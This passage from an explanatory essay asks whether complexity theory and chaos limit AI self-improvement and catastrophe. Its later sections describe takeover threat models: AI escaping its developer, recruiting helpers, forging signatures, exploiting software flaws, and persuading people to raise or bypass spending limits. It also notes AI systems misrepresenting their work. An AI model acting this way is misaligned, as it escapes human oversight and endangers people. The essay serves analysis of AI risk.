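The exponent λ is below 1 when researchers duplicate one another's work. With λ = 0.4, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 32 percent. The exponent β describes how much harder improvements become as A grows. With β = 1 and a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate halves each time A doubles.

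If AI does all the research, R is proportional to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). This rate rises with A if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is greater than 1. Economists call r the returns to research effort. The table assumes β = 1 and a first doubling in five months, close to the recent pace of efficiency gains.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
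|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.23 times | 12.6 years |
| 1 | The same | 4.2 years |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times | 2.4 years |

Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times better. At r = 1.2, the equation implies infinitely many doublings in just over three years, so it must stop being accurate before then.

The table also assumes a fixed stock of chips. If the stock keeps growing, software progress need not slow down even when r is below 1. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total number of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. With r = 0.7 and fully automated research, software growth in the equation then settles at about 16-fold a year, compared with sixfold by one recent estimate.

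### Estimates of r

When software and research input have both grown at steady rates for long enough, r equals software's growth rate divided by that of research input. But both are difficult to measure. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) and Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* report the following estimates.

| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| US economy as a whole | about 0.3 |
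| Computer chess | 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15 |
| Computer vision | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Linear programming | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| SAT solvers | 1.3 to 6.9 |

The ranges in the last four rows are 90 percent intervals. Chess has the best data, because developers of the Stockfish program test every proposed change and record how much it improves play. Epoch AI converted those gains into equivalent amounts of extra computing time and used the number of tests as the research input. For each of the other four fields, it had only a single average rate of progress and a count of the people publishing on the subject.

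Even the chess figure is uncertain. It is little more than one standard error from 1, and the researchers could not correct for the way progress may attract effort as well as result from it. They also found that simply dividing the growth rates probably gives much too high a figure for chess.

Estimates for AI itself tend to be higher. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, give central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The uncertainty extends below 1 here too, and they describe their measures of research input and output as very imperfect. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a value of 1.25, with an uncertainty of about a factor of ten in one of the underlying parameters.

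Rough calculations of r from figures that Cunningham and colleagues collect give very different results depending on the data chosen. Apart from a lower figure for small models, estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency range from 2.5-fold to tenfold. Staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year, and the number of chips grew 3.3-fold. Comparing a 2.5-fold gain with the growth in chips gives r = 0.8, while comparing a tenfold gain with a doubling of staff gives r = 3.3.

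The estimates also measure different things. The vision data measure the computation needed for training, and the reinforcement learning data measure the number of examples needed. Neither is a close measure of how much research AI can do with a given amount of computation, which is what the growth model requires. On balance, the evidence for AI favors a value somewhat above 1, but it is too weak for a forecast to rely on it heavily.

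### Is computing power a bottleneck?

AI researchers run experiments, which use chips, but the simple model assumes that research requires only thinking. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and final training runs took the other 10 percent.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how well research labor can replace computing power. In their baseline model, labor is a good substitute, and a software explosion is possible. Their alternative model takes into account that experiments have to grow with the largest training runs. In that model, labor can hardly replace computing power, so a vast increase in AI researchers would achieve little without more chips. The data are compatible with both models.

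Suppose a company has enough chips to run 100 experiments a month. If useful experiments must always use a fixed share of the computing power of a full training run, the company can run 100 a month whether it has a thousand researchers or a million, though better researchers would choose the experiments more carefully. If small experiments are enough, the researchers can run many more, and each gain in efficiency reduces the computing power the next experiments need.

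The evidence is mixed. Researchers have long used small models to predict how larger ones will perform, as the scaling curves show. However, Cunningham and colleagues cite an analysis in which training efficiency improved by about 1.5 times a year for small models and 2.5 times a year for the largest. Tests on small models would have missed much of the improvement in the largest models. Epoch AI adds that software and hardware have improved at similar rates, perhaps because new hardware lets researchers try new ideas.

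People can be a bottleneck as well. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes AI that does the same research tasks more efficiently from AI that can do more of the tasks. Suppose a project takes 100 days, including 10 days of tasks that only people can do. Even infinitely fast AI could only shorten the project to 10 days, a tenfold speed-up. If AI took over enough of the remaining tasks to cut the human share to five days, the limit would rise to twentyfold. An acceleration can continue only if the share of tasks that need people keeps shrinking.

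Training runs also take time, currently three months or more for some models. Companies can shorten them or keep improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but nobody knows how far either approach can go.

### Why complexity theory does not supply r

A lower bound applies to a fixed problem. But r depends on how fast AI researchers find improvements, and they can choose what to improve. They can adopt a different architecture, use different training data, or find that a smaller model works well enough. No theorem covers all of these options, because nobody has defined AI research as a single mathematical problem with a size n.

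Worst-case hardness is a poor guide to r, as SAT solvers illustrate. SAT is NP-complete, yet SAT solving is the only software field above whose whole interval lies above 1. The estimate is based on very little data, but progress has probably been rapid because developers improve solvers on the formulas people actually use, not the worst possible ones.

Walsh's example has the same weakness. Faster machines would bring only slow gains if progress in AI required solving ever larger instances of a problem that takes 2^n steps. But a researcher can use any training method that improves on the current one, without finding the best method or proving that it is the best.

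Benthall's argument is stronger where data are scarce. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even the current pace. In mathematics and programming, however, models now learn from their own attempts because a computer can check the results. Biology mostly lacks this advantage, but AI research largely has it, since an AI agent can change a training program and measure whether it runs faster.

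### The floor under matrix multiplication

Complexity theory does set a firm limit on matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the computation in neural networks. In November 2026, OpenAI proved exactly how the required computation grows with the size of the matrices.

To multiply two 2 × 2 matrices, the schoolbook method needs eight multiplications and Strassen's 1969 method needs seven. Strassen's method also works when the four entries of each matrix are themselves matrices, so it can be repeated at every level. For 1,024 × 1,024 matrices there are ten levels, and the total number of multiplications falls from 8^10, about 1.07 billion, to 7^10, about 282 million. This repeated saving gives the method its exponent of about 2.81.

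Over the next half century, researchers lowered the exponent to about 2.371. OpenAI's proof in October that 9/4, or 2.25, is achievable did not construct the algorithm. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, then gave an explicit one. It starts from a way of packing several polynomial multiplications together, so that c multiplications yield results from c + 2 products. Repeating and combining these packings gives a method like Strassen's for larger matrices, with an exponent as close as one likes to

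(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

With c = 10 this is about 2.367, slightly better than the earlier record. With c = 100 it is about 2.261, and it approaches 9/4 as c grows.

The lower bound was more surprising. Many theorists had expected the true exponent to be 2, the smallest possible value because the answer alone has n^2 entries. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that, for every n, any algorithm for multiplying n × n matrices needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. The proof is by contradiction. A faster algorithm could be used to keep shrinking certain networks that test whether all the words in a list are different, until the networks were smaller than a separate theorem allows. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026)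 describes an independent rebuild of the Lean proof that passed two different checking programs.

Methods used in practice need far more multiplications than this lower bound. For n = 10,000, the schoolbook method takes 10^12 multiplications, 2,000 times the lower bound of 5 × 10^8. Pass calls the new algorithm "galactic", meaning that its constants are too large for any practical use, and the standard software libraries still use the n^3 method. *FalconGEMM* (Zhu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used Strassen's method and similar ones on current chips and outperformed those libraries by 8 to 18 percent. Much of the theoretical saving is lost because the chips spend extra time moving intermediate results in and out of memory.

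Even if engineers someday reached the lower bound, AI could keep getting more efficient. The theorem concerns the exact product of two arbitrary matrices, which developers can avoid computing. A network that uses only a tenth of its parameters for each token does about a tenth of the multiplications. Multiplying 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones reduces the work per multiplication, which the theorem does not measure. A better training method might also let a smaller network do the same job.

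### How much AI research does AI do?

AI's share of the work at the leading companies has risen quickly. Chan and colleagues, who include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, collect the companies' own figures. At Anthropic, AI wrote a few percent of the approved code in January 2025 and more than 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Google reports using AI in almost all work that involves code, technical design or generating research ideas.

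These shares do not translate directly into faster progress. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. AI systems also make mistakes that people have to find, and some misrepresent what they have done. GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. But Chan and colleagues note that if recent trends continue, AI would be able to automate months-long AI research projects around mid-2028.

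Cunningham and colleagues have estimated how close this is to a self-sustaining acceleration, one that would continue without more people or chips. While research is only partly automated, r must be multiplied by two other numbers, which measure how much more research a more capable AI gets done and how much capability rises with better algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds 1.

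Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this requires each extra point on Epoch's capability index to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. Since the arrival of coding agents, the gain has been about 9 percent per point. Over ten points, that makes research 2.4 times as productive, compared with 4 times at the threshold. The calculation relies on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, which are a poor substitute for measured output. But the gain per point has been rising, so they do not rule out reaching the threshold in the near future.

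Companies could narrow this uncertainty considerably by publishing the figures that Cunningham and colleagues ask for: the training compute of recent models, the share of technical advances that AI produced, and how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI labor.

### Growth that stops far above human level

People disagree partly because they define "explosion" differently. Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as capability that reaches infinity in finite time, which cannot happen because a finite computer can only do a finite amount of work. Chan and colleagues use the term for years of progress compressed into months or less, which could happen even if capability has a limit. They calculate that, with r between 1.2 and 1.9, full automation could make progress ten times faster than today within about a year and a half if no other bottleneck appeared.

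The acceleration could be brief if the easy gains run out. Some programs already run at half of a chip's maximum speed, so improving them can at most double their efficiency. Progress also stalls when AI improves only one part of a process. If training consists of two steps that use the same amount of compute, eliminating the compute for one only halves the total, and any further gain has to come from the other. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI progress to come in spurts, speeding up for a while and then slowing again.

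Even with r below 1, a spurt could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI can do research at expert level, for about what it costs to run today's systems, one leading company's current computing power could support the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. Suppose automation multiplies research input by 1,000 and r is 0.7. Progress jumps at once and then gradually slows, but by the growth equation the software improves by a factor of 1,000^(0.7/0.3), or 10 million, before the pace returns to its starting level. With λ = 0.4 and a starting pace of sixfold a year, that takes about three years, compared with nine at the starting pace. With r = 0.3, the value for the whole economy, the software improves only about 19-fold before the pace returns to its starting level.

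This calculation ignores every bottleneck, and a ceiling on software efficiency could stop the growth well before a factor of 10 million. No theorem establishes where that ceiling is. A human brain can do expert research on about 20 watts, and a one-gigawatt data center uses as much power as 50 million brains. Chips may never be as efficient as brains, but there is no known reason for improvement to end at the human level.

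Growth could also stop at different levels in different fields. Cunningham and colleagues consider an acceleration confined to "narrow" abilities, such as optimizing algorithms, where a computer can quickly check the result. Mukunda expects something similar, because a cancer experiment on living patients takes years however clever its designers are. Mukunda also points out that the scientists at Los Alamos accounted for only 4 percent of the Manhattan Project's cost, while 80 percent went to the plants that made the uranium and plutonium.

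## Which catastrophic scenarios depend on solving hard problems?

Published scenarios of an AI catastrophe rarely depend on exact solutions to intractable problems. Most require an AI that does research, writes software, plans and persuades better than the people and institutions it competes with. The main exception is codebreaking, where computational hardness does protect people. Plans that depend on long, exact forecasts are also unlikely to work, because small errors grow too fast.

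### The capabilities that scenarios assume

*AI 2027* (Daniel Kokotajlo and co-authors, April 2025) is a forecast written as a story in which a company automates its programming and then its research. In one of the two endings, an AI with goals of its own wins the government's trust, builds a robot economy and kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe an AI that escapes from its developer, acquires money and human helpers, and spreads an engineered disease.

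The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, covers a wider range of dangers, including cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. Its first edition listed capabilities that could help an AI escape human control, such as deception, persuasion, copying itself and developing other AI systems. None of these capabilities requires exact answers to worst-case problems.

| Capability | Its role in the scenarios | What would be enough |
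|---|---|---|
| AI research | Speeds up growth in capability | A method better than the last one |
| Other research | Produces weapons, robots and materials | A design that works |
| Software work | Gets into computers or out of confinement | One flaw that nobody has fixed |
| Strategy | Outmaneuvers companies and governments | Better decisions than theirs, on average |
| Persuasion | Wins trust and recruits helpers | Success with some of the people approached |
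| Forecasting | Helps choose between plans | More accurate odds than rivals have |
| Codebreaking | Reads secrets and forges signatures | The exact key, or a forgery that passes the check |

Only the last row requires an exact answer to a problem that someone designed to be hard. No program can find every flaw in every other program, but an intruder needs to find only one. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws in almost every piece of software it tried, including several encryption libraries. The flaws in those libraries were programming mistakes, so exploiting them didn't require solving the mathematical problems behind the encryption.

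Researchers often avoid the hard problem too. Some versions of protein folding are exponentially difficult, but in 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins accurately by learning from known structures, without simulating the physics exactly. The writer Ramez Naam had used the problem's difficulty as an example of why AI could not take off quickly.

### Better than people is enough

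In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern Branwen breaks arguments like Naam's into steps: most important tasks are computationally hard, so the best agent can solve only slightly larger instances than its rivals can; solving those instances brings only slightly greater rewards; and the extra rewards make little difference in the long run, even for many AIs together. The conclusion follows if every step is true, but Branwen argues that each is false or doubtful.

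The step about instance size is right for algorithms whose running time grows as 2^n, where even a huge increase in compute adds little to the largest n they can handle. Branwen has a stronger objection to the next step, which is about rewards. A shipping company that keeps 3 percent of its revenue as profit can increase that profit by half if better routes cut its costs by 1.5 percent of revenue. It doesn't need the shortest possible routes, and an approximate method has already found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.05 percent of the shortest.

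Small advantages also add up over repeated contests. No one knows how to play chess perfectly, but by 2016 the program Komodo had a rating of 3358, compared with a peak of about 2882 for Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever. The standard formula gives Komodo an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^((2882 − 3358)/400)) ≈ 0.94

per game. If we treat this as its chance of winning each game, it would win a five-game match 99.8 percent of the time. Real games also end in draws, which this simple calculation leaves out. An advantage can be much smaller than this and still be decisive. A competitor who wins 55 percent of independent contests will win the majority of 1,001 of them more than 99.9 percent of the time.

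But repetition can also work against an AI. If a secret plan has 20 steps, each with a 95 percent chance of success, and one failure exposes it, the plan succeeds only 36 percent of the time. Better heuristics are therefore most dangerous where an AI can fail without losing much and try again.

An AI that is no better than a person at any single task can still have an advantage, because it can be copied and run faster. A Go champion needs years of training, while anyone with the hardware can copy a trained Go program. *AI 2027* imagines 200,000 copies of a model doing the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers, each sped up 30 times. At that speed, an AI would do about three and a half years of work in the six weeks a committee took to respond. It estimates that this workforce would make algorithms improve only about four times faster, because of bottlenecks such as computing power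 for experiments.

Branwen also points out that consequences can be enormous even when returns diminish. A cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse, and a person has 113 times as many as a cat. Each extra neuron probably adds less than the one before, yet people have remade the planet and driven many other species to extinction.

Aaronson makes the same point with a joke about two hikers running from a bear. A hiker only needs to outrun the other hiker, not the bear. Likewise, an AI could change the world just by outdoing people, without overcoming any fundamental limit. Alvy (2025) quotes the joke in Spanish in *El nuevo horizonte de la complejidad computacional*.

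This argument shows that hard problems would not prevent an AI from gaining a decisive advantage, but not that any AI will gain one. People can use AI too, so an AI that is far better than an unaided person may have little advantage over a government with a similar AI.

### How fast small errors grow

Chaos theory provides a better argument for limits on AI than computational complexity does. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially, so even unlimited computing power cannot predict the system's exact state far ahead. Heninger (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, demonstrates this with an idealized pinball machine in which a ball bounces between three round disks.

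Suppose we know the ball's path only to within a distance d. Two paths that far apart hit the curved edge of a disk at slightly different points, where the surface faces directions that differ by at least d/R (in radians). Reflection doubles the difference. By the time the ball reaches the next disk, the two paths are therefore at least

2 × L × d / R = 5d

apart. The uncertainty grows at least fivefold with every bounce. After 12 bounces it has grown by 5^12, or about 244 million, which turns the width of an atom into 2.4 cm.

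| Uncertainty at launch | Bounces until it exceeds the radius of a disk |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimeters | 4 |
| 100 nanometers | 8 |
| 0.1 nanometers, about the width of an atom | 12 |

Each row is a thousand times more precise than the one above but gains only four bounces. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from going much beyond the last row.

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) give the weather as the classic real example of chaos. After about ten days, detailed simulations of the atmosphere do worse than guesses from historical averages. Because the uncertainty grows exponentially, the length of a useful forecast grows only with the logarithm of the measurements' precision, as with the pinball table.

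A planner therefore cannot rely on a long chain of exactly predicted events. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes a story in which a confined AI says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice, setting off a series of events that ends with the AI in control of the world. Some event in the chain will depend on something chaotic, so the plan will fail however intelligent the planner is.

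Chaos may also limit persuasion. An AI with a perfect simulation of someone's brain could test thousands of arguments on it and use the one that worked. But groups of neurons can behave chaotically, and errors in simulating them then typically grow large in less than a second. Where a brain behaves this way, even the most accurate copy would soon stop matching the original. It is uncertain how far this affects behavior, because chaos is hard to distinguish from noise in recordings of whole brains.

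Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence also matters less for long-term goals, where even the best planner relies on rough rules. Their evidence includes Swedish data in which doctors, judges and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts suggests a different explanation for this pattern, that leaders may need other skills, such as charisma. It also doubts Barak and Edelman's conclusion that people aided by narrow AI could compete with a superintelligence, because intelligence still gives some advantage in a chaotic world.

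### Plans that need no exact forecast

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* acknowledges that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact state is not. An insurer can set prices without knowing which houses will burn down. Persuasion can work the same way. If one message convinces 3 percent of a million readers and another convinces 4 percent, the second convinces 10,000 more people, and its author doesn't need to know in advance who they will be.

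A planner can also correct errors as it goes. If a pinball player could nudge the ball to within 1 mm of its intended path after every bounce, the error would grow fivefold to only about 5 mm by the next disk, and the game could continue indefinitely. Heninger notes that pinball experts do something similar. They catch the ball with the flippers and aim it up ramps that return it to them, which avoids the chaotic part of the board.

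Readers on the forum LessWrong raised this objection to both pieces. One wrote in response to *Superintelligence is not omniscience* that a capable system would make plans that do not rely on predicting unpredictable things. Another wrote in response to *You can't predict a game of pinball* that the more a planner can control events, the less it needs accurate long-range forecasts.

*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that the argument from chaos would apply equally to people, who still run companies and win wars. To show that an AI could not do much better, someone would have to show that people have already found nearly all the predictable patterns in the world. Nobody has shown this, and continued progress in science suggests that it is false. Chaos rules out plans that need exact foresight over long periods, but an AI could still use ordinary plans and correct them often.

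### Codebreaking

Being slightly better than other codebreakers doesn't help unless it is enough to break the code. If trying every key would take 10 trillion years, a machine a million times faster still needs 10 million years. Good encryption can therefore stop an adversary far more capable than its designers, as long as no shortcut exists.

AI might discover a shortcut for breaking ciphers. Anthropic tested Mythos on weakened versions of well-known ciphers, which researchers use to judge the full versions' safety margin. AES-128, one of the most widely used ciphers, scrambles its input in 10 rounds. Mythos made the best known attack on a 7-round version 200 to 800 times faster, but the attacker would still need to choose about 2^105 messages and get them encrypted with the secret key, which is far too many to be practical.

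Another cipher, LEA, protects small devices and has 24 rounds. In a single step, Mythos reduced the number of messages needed to attack a 13-round version from 2^98, which was far out of reach, to fewer than 2^30, or about a billion. The attack runs on a desktop computer in under an hour. Neither attack works against the full version of its cipher.

Anthropic's quantum attack on structured lattices is still far from practical. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a group of independent cryptographers expects the attack to improve, though perhaps not enough to matter in practice. The group recommends hybrid systems, which combine two schemes based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both.

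If an attack did become practical, it would put old secrets at risk as well as new ones. The NSA says adversaries are already storing encrypted data to unlock later (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). A message sent in 2027 that must stay secret for 25 years needs encryption that will survive until 2052, because nobody can re-encrypt an adversary's stored copy.

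Digital signatures confirm that a payment order or software update comes from its supposed sender. Ya Libnan's *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, warns that a practical method for breaking the mathematics behind these signatures could allow forgery. An AI that could forge them could steal money or take control of computers without deceiving anyone directly, which would remove several difficult steps from takeover scenarios.

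The damage would depend on how quickly institutions replaced the broken schemes. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the US government has moved its deadline for completing the switch to quantum-resistant encryption from 2035 to 2030. Some equipment contains encryption that no one can update, and many organizations do not know which algorithms they use. If only public-key encryption failed, banks and governments could fall back on ordinary ciphers with keys exchanged in person, but this would be slow and expensive.

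Strong encryption also protects only against attacks on the encryption itself. Branwen notes that the documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 describe many ways the NSA got around encryption without any mathematical breakthrough, including stealing keys and exploiting flaws in software. An AI with those skills could use the same methods.

### Does Rice's theorem make safety unverifiable?

Some people use theorems about hard problems to argue that AI cannot be dangerous, and others use them to argue that nobody can verify that an AI is safe. The second argument usually relies on Rice's theorem, which the Infinite Choice Barrier also used. The theorem implies that no algorithm can tell for every program whether it is safe. Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey includes it alongside theorems on "unverifiability" and "uncontainability", and concludes that such results rule out 100 percent guarantees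 of security.

No checker can tell, for every program, whether it will ever delete a certain file. For any program P that cannot touch the file, we can write a new program that runs P and then deletes the file. The new program deletes the file exactly when P stops, so the checker could tell whether each such program stops, which Turing proved impossible in 1936. In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and co-authors used the same construction, with harming people in place of deleting a file, to argue that nobody can contain a superintelligence.

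The theorem is correct, but it concerns a checker that must give the right answer for every program. A developer needs to check only one program, and can design it to be easy to check. Suppose an AI can spend money only through a small separate program that approves at most ten payments a day, each of up to $100. An engineer can read that program and confirm that it never approves more than $1,000 a day, whatever the AI does. The engineer doesn't need to understand the AI, but someone must make sure the AI cannot bypass or alter the payment program.

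A checker can also avoid the theorem by rejecting every program that does not come with a proof of safety. It rejects some safe programs but never approves an unsafe one. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and co-authors completed such a proof for seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code. Such proofs have taken experts years, but AI systems that write computer-checked mathematics could make them much less work.

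A single pass through a neural network always stops after a fixed number of steps, so undecidability isn't an obstacle to checking its behavior. We could in principle test every possible input, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^4,699 prompts of 1,000 tokens, which is too many to test. Guy Katz and co-authors proved in 2017 that checking simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, but this too is a worst-case result, and their software verified useful properties of small networks.

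Nobody can prove anything close to general safety for today's largest models, because they are enormous and their developers did not design them to be checkable. We also lack a precise definition of harm to put into a proof, and the AI in the payment example could still spend its $1,000 on something dangerous or persuade someone to raise the limit. These problems are serious, but Rice's theorem doesn't cause any of them. Brcic and Yampolskiy caution that some impossibility theorems are too specific or rest on hidden assumptions, and they describe one result on the uncontrollability of AI as holding only "under degenerate conditions".

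### Which scenarios do the limits weaken?

Limits on computation and prediction affect the scenarios very differently.

| Scenario | Effect of the limits | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An AI sets off a long chain of exactly predicted events | Weakened | Small errors grow exponentially |
| An AI controls people by simulating their brains | Probably weakened | Parts of the brain may be chaotic |
| An AI breaks strong encryption | Weakened while the assumptions hold | An approximate key is useless |
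| AI research brings an explosion in capability | Possibly slowed | Experiments need chips and time |
| An AI develops new weapons or a robot economy | Slowed | Physical tests and construction take time |
| AI agents exploit flaws in ordinary software | Untouched | One flaw is enough |
| Many AI copies gain money and influence | Untouched | They need only outperform people |
| People gradually hand important decisions to AI | Untouched | No hard problem is involved |

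Of the three weakened scenarios, complexity theory weakens only the one about encryption. Where the limits slow a scenario, the delay comes mostly from limited hardware and the pace of physical work, and no theorem establishes how long it will last.

Slower progress could still matter a great deal, because it would give people more time to notice problems, test safeguards and agree on rules. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from outperforming the best programmers to superintelligence in about nine months. If bottlenecks made that four times slower, it would take three years. The delay would not make the later steps of the scenario any harder for a sufficiently capable AI.

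Showing that one route to catastrophe would fail also does little to refute a scenario that has several. Yudkowsky and Soares present their story as only one example of how an AI might win. They compare the problem to playing a strong chess program, where we can expect to lose even though we can't predict the moves. That comparison assumes that the AI is much stronger than its opponents, and neither the hardness of NP-complete problems nor the unpredictability of the weather settles whether it would be.
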